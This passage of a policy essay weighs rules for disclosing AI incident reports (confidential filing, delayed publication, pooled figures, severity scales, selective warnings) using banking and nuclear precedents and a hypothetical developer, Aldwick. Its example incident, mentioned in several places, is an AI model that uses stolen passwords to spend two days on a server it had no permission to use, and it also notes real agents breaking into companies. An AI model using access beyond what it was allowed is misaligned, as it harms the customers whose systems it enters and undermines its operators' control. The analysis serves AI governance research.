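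Departures can also increase the number of incidents if customers move to a less safe developer. If a rival's model causes three times as many serious incidents per task as Aldwick's, and half of Aldwick's work moves there, the expected number of serious incidents across all the work Aldwick originally did doubles. Customers could easily make this move if the rival looked safer only because it monitored less.

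So the fifth premise is probably true of some reports and false of others, and the rules for publishing them can change which.

### Reports that only a regulator reads

The simplest way to stop a report from becoming a public signal is to give it to a regulator in confidence, as under SB 53. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) makes the usual argument for confidentiality, which is that it makes developers less hesitant to report incidents that could damage their reputations. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a voluntary system with confidentiality guaranteed by statute. It argues that existing databases without such guarantees mostly collect incidents that have already made the news.

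Both draw on existing confidential reporting systems, the best known of which is in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has collected reports of near misses and mistakes from American pilots and others. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. NASA then removes the names and publishes many of the accounts so that other pilots can learn from them.

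That is harder to do with only a handful of frontier developers. Readers could trace an account of a model that spent two days on a server it had no permission to use to Aldwick as soon as one employee talked. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, nevertheless recommends a pilot scheme along similar lines, with legal protection for developers that report early and candidly and a duty to share the lessons across the industry.

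Confidentiality has a less obvious cost, which Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, works out for banks. In his model each bank knows whether it is sound or needs more capital. The regulator inspects the banks that claim to be sound and catches a false claim with probability m. It can't impose heavy fines, so the worst that a lying bank can expect is an order to raise the capital it needed anyway. A weak bank will admit its trouble only if the regulator sometimes lets it off. If banks that claim to be sound, and that the regulator doesn't catch lying, never have to raise capital, then

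chance of letting off a bank that admits trouble ≥ 1 − m

A regulator that catches 80 per cent of lies has to let off one honest weak bank in five, and one that catches 30 per cent has to let off seven in ten. Depositors know this, so they charge all the banks higher interest. Berlin therefore finds that publishing is more likely to be the better policy when the regulator's inspections are inaccurate.

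The model fits frontier AI worryingly well, because states are only beginning to learn how to inspect these developers and a $1 million penalty is small. If California wanted Aldwick to be frank about its AI system, it might have to treat the company leniently afterwards.

### Publishing later

Reporting rules can delay disclosure until it can no longer start a run. Since 2010, American law has required the Federal Reserve to disclose, about two years after each loan, which bank borrowed from its discount window, the standing facility for short-term loans. By then the bank has usually either repaid the loan or failed.

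Banks avoided the discount window even when the Federal Reserve did not publish borrowers' names. In *Discount Window Stigma During the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis*, Armantier and colleagues (2015) compared the window's interest rate with what banks bid for similar loans at auction. Banks were willing to pay roughly 0.44 percentage points more to avoid the window. They seem to have feared that others would find out or guess that they had borrowed from it. Promising to delay publication may therefore do little to persuade a nervous developer to report.

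European law lets a listed bank delay disclosing a temporary shortage of cash, such as a need for emergency central bank loans. The bank must show that disclosure would endanger both itself and the financial system, that delay serves the public interest, and that it can keep the information secret. Its regulator must also agree. If a sufficiently accurate rumour gets out, the bank must publish as soon as possible. An AI developer couldn't use this exception, but the rule about rumours would suit an AI reporting law. Aldwick would have a reason to write a full account during the delay, because a rumour could force it to publish at short notice.

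The exception addresses a complaint from the Northern Rock episode. Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, told Parliament that he would have preferred to lend to Northern Rock in secret, but that European market abuse rules prevented it. The European Commission disagreed with his reading. A year later the Bank did lend in secret, up to £61.6 billion, to RBS and HBOS. Neither bank suffered a run over the loans, and the public heard of them only in November 2009. But the secrecy that protected HBOS's depositors also meant that Lloyds' shareholders voted to take over HBOS in November 2008 without knowing about its emergency loan.

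American securities law has a narrower exception. A listed company can postpone its four-day cybersecurity filing if the Attorney General finds that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. Fear of losing customers doesn't qualify. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and extensions can bring the total to 120 without a special order from the SEC. AT&T learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records for nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T disclosed the breach in July.

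For AI, the right delay depends on what customers could do with the news. A two-year delay would outlast most frontier models. Thirty days might be enough to find the cause of Aldwick's incident, but customers that have given the model access to their servers need a warning sooner. The regulator can also receive reports before the public does. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes tracking how types of AI incident spread, as health agencies track disease, which requires reports in real time or close to it. A law could require developers to report incidents to officials immediately and warn exposed customers directly, with publication a month later.

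### Pooled figures and fixed dates

Officials can also publish totals without naming developers, as the New York clearing house did with banks during panics. This protects a weak developer only while the average is good. Suppose customers know only the average and will stay with any developer they expect to be above 50. If four developers have a condition of 70 and one has 40, the average is 64 and customers stay with all five. If three are at 40 and two at 60, the average is 48 and customers leave all five, including the two sound ones.

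Pooling also fails to hide which developer had an incident if the others deny involvement. Suppose a summary lists one serious incident among the five developers. Each of the four uninvolved developers gains by announcing that the incident wasn't theirs, and customers have some reason to believe them, since state laws forbid false statements about catastrophic risk. After all four deny it, everyone knows the incident was Aldwick's. Officials could prevent this by making each summary cover a longer period or more companies, but readers would learn less from the less specific total.

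Publishing on fixed dates would keep developers' names in the reports but remove the alarm that a report's arrival can cause. If each developer published on the first Monday of the month, whether or not anything had happened, customers couldn't infer anything from the appearance of a report and would have to read it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and posts notices of events at nuclear plants and other licensed sites every working day. Most concern faulty equipment or similar problems and attract little attention. This record shows that routine can make frequent notices unremarkable, but it doesn't prove that they are safe for a company with rivals, because households can't easily abandon a nuclear plant.

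If reports come out on fixed dates, customers who expect bad news may leave beforehand. Urgent warnings also can't wait for the scheduled date, so Aldwick would still have to tell the hospital software company straight away to change its passwords.

### How bad, and how sure

When a report mentions stolen passwords and a two-day intrusion, readers have to decide for themselves how serious the incident was. A severity scale gives them all the same starting point. Nuclear regulators use a scale from 1 to 7, with each level about ten times as severe as the one below, and rate events of no safety significance 0. If most of Aldwick's reports were rated 0 or 1, customers would learn to ignore those and pay attention to higher ratings.

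Early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan's regulator rated the Fukushima accident 4 on 12 March 2011, then raised the rating to 5 on 18 March and 7 on 12 April. Each revision was bad news and gave people less reason to trust the next rating. AI has no agreed scale for rating incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find no standard way to classify them, so companies may sort similar events differently. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that efforts at transparency will be unreliable until such standards exist. They also think New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file.

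A rating scale becomes riskier if a high rating can cut customers off, as the money market funds' 30 per cent line could cut off investors. The recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would widen incident reporting and let California order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. Both measures could make people safer. But if customers thought a rating of 5 would lead to a shutdown, a rating of 4 would give each of them a reason to leave, even if nobody else did. The state could reduce this effect by deciding on shutdowns separately from ratings and giving customers time to move when the danger allowed it.

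Stating how uncertain a report is costs very little and could matter more than the rating. The Morris–Shin formula assumes that people know how precise the public signal is. Aldwick's hurried report has a typical error of 15 points, and with r = 0.75 customers who know this give it a weight of 0.31, for an expected loss of 33. If they all take it to be as accurate as their own tests, which have a typical error of 5, they give it a weight of 0.80:

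expected loss = 0.2² × 25 + 0.8² × 225 = 145

That is nearly six times the loss of 25 with no report. Even customers who cared only about the truth would have a loss of 62.5 instead of 22.5 if they made this mistake. The report would prevent most of this harm if it included a line stating that the engineers don't yet know the cause and that the estimate could be off by 15 points either way, and if readers believed it.

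Sidhu and colleagues describe a simple scheme in which the reporter marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. The same labels would work for causes. The SEC's cybersecurity rule already does something somewhat similar. A company that lacks some of the required facts at the deadline must say so and amend its filing within four business days of determining them.

### Publishing the repair with the problem

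Software companies have long published problems alongside their solutions. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, privately tells a company about a flaw and normally gives it 90 days to release a fix. If the company meets the deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. If the company misses the deadline, the team publishes anyway. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days.

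The deadline matters because a developer that could wait for a perfect repair might never publish. It also has to be realistic, because an engineer can often repair faulty code in days, but training a model to stop misusing passwords may take months, and nobody can be certain that the training has worked. Aldwick might have to publish a partial remedy, such as new limits on which servers the model can reach.

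In the European Commission's current template, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, the first report covers what went wrong and the likely cause, and the final report gives the root cause. A rule could keep the first report confidential and publish the final one. GovAI would also require developers to plan how they will fix each failure, and officials would check that they do. If officials published the result of that check, customers would not have to rely on Aldwick's own claim that it had fixed the problem.

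Customers that fear a run need a different remedy, an assurance that the model will keep working long enough for them to leave later. If Aldwick had set aside $90 million, a month's spending, that it could use only to keep the service running, the hospital software company would have time to move and much less reason to hurry. Such a reserve is the closest thing to deposit insurance that a developer could offer by itself, but it would not help a customer that had good reason to think the model dangerous.

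### Telling some people and not others

Most of these rules change a report's content or timing. In *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (2008), Cornand and Heinemann instead change how many people receive the report. They keep the 2002 payoffs and welfare measure but give the public signal to only a share P of the population. Everyone else has only their private signal.

Those who get the signal now have less reason to follow it, because they know that many of the people they want to match haven't seen it. The factor that shrinks the weight on their own information becomes (1 − rP) in place of (1 − r). The average loss over the whole population is

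P × [α + β(1 − rP)²] / [α + β(1 − rP)]² + (1 − P)/β

This is lowest at

P = (1 + α/β) / (3r)

or at P = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. It is therefore best to leave some people out whenever α/β is less than 3r − 1. For Aldwick, with r = 0.75, the best share is 49 per cent. Those customers give the report a weight of 0.15, and the average loss over all customers falls to 24.1, against 25 with no report and 33.3 if everyone gets it.

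Giving everyone a vaguer report works less well than giving a precise one to only some customers. With these figures, any blurred version that still carries some information leaves customers with a loss above 25 if everyone receives it. Cornand and Heinemann show that, in their model generally, a publisher that can choose what share of customers receives a report should always make it as precise as possible and limit that share.

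News usually spreads beyond its first recipients, though. *Optimal Public Information Dissemination* (Hüning and Meub, 2016) models this by having people who didn't receive the original report act later, after getting a second-hand version from the media or from watching what others did. The original recipients know this will happen, so they expect the report to influence nearly everyone and rely on it more heavily from the start. The table applies the paper's formula to Aldwick's figures. ρ is the share of the second-hand version's error variance that comes from the original report, so a higher ρ means a more faithful copy.

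| Who hears about the report | Weight the first readers give it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 25.0 |
| Half the customers, and it goes no further | 0.15 | 24.1 |
| Half, and the rest hear a rough version (ρ = 0.5) | 0.20 | 24.6 |
| Half, and the rest hear a close copy (ρ = 0.9) | 0.28 | 29.5 |
| Everyone at once | 0.31 | 33.3 |

The gain from telling half the customers is small, and it becomes a loss if the copy is faithful. The best share of customers to tell also falls. Cornand and Heinemann's formula gives two thirds when public and private signals are equally precise and people care almost entirely about matching each other. Hüning and Meub find that the best share is 38 per cent if ρ is 0.5, and 28 per cent if it is 0.75. Saying nothing can be best if the signal is very rough and the copy is faithful, but precise news can spread without doing harm.

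In practice, someone has to choose which half of the customers gets the report. Those customers could leave before the others knew there was a reason to. Neither version of the model includes a developer that can fail. The SEC's Regulation Fair Disclosure, adopted in 2000, generally stops listed companies from giving important news to chosen investors or analysts before the public. The rule exists because selective disclosure lets the people who receive the news profit at others' expense.

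It is better to choose which customers to warn by their need to know than by a percentage. European data protection law requires a company to tell its regulator about a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also tell the affected people directly if the risk to them is high. Aldwick could similarly warn customers that had given the model access to their servers. Those customers would probably tell others, so the table suggests that Aldwick should have an accurate public account ready soon afterwards.

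### What silence costs

All of these rules except the severity scale and the error range involve withholding information from somebody, and people can imagine something worse than what was withheld. A rumour about Aldwick also becomes a public signal once everyone is talking about it. People seldom know how accurate a rumour is, and overestimating a signal's accuracy was the most damaging mistake in the calculations above. A published account can also be corrected. Hugging Face could clear up the story about Modal within a day because it had already posted a technical account that it could amend.

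A regulator's silence can frighten people by itself. Suppose officials publish a bulletin every month. A serious incident happens in one month in twenty, and officials then hold the bulletin back nine times out of ten. In other months they miss it one time in twenty, for dull reasons such as staff holidays. When no bulletin appears, the chance that something serious has happened is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 49 per cent

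Customers who had put that chance at 5 per cent now put it at nearly 50 per cent, and they suspect every developer at once. Berlin cites a model by Bouvard, Chaigneau and De Motta in which depositors sometimes run on all banks because the regulator has withheld its information. Rules that fix the length of a delay in advance avoid much of the problem, since customers can then infer nothing from silence within the normal period. Discretion to withhold news in an emergency makes the problem worse.

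Confidential reports can also leak. Readers of a leaked report learn what happened and that somebody wanted to hide it, so they may react more strongly than if they had read the same words on Aldwick's website. Both thieves and journalists would want a database of confidential incident reports. Experts consulted about reporting attacks on AI agents for *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) warned of data leaks and of attacks on the reporting system itself. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent AI incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the companies that the agents had broken into. Official reporting rules played no part, so making official reports confidential would not have kept the incidents secret.

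Secrecy also protects regulators from scrutiny. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open warnings about its safety and soundness, about three times the average for similar banks. The warnings were confidential, so depositors couldn't act on them, and nobody outside could ask why the supervisors hadn't forced the bank to fix the problems. Publishing the warnings might have started the run earlier, perhaps while the losses were smaller. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests a partial safeguard for AI, in which governments support independent incident databases and use them to check what the industry reports. If officials received Aldwick's report confidentially and did nothing, an outside record of the same incident would at least give someone a reason to ask them about it.
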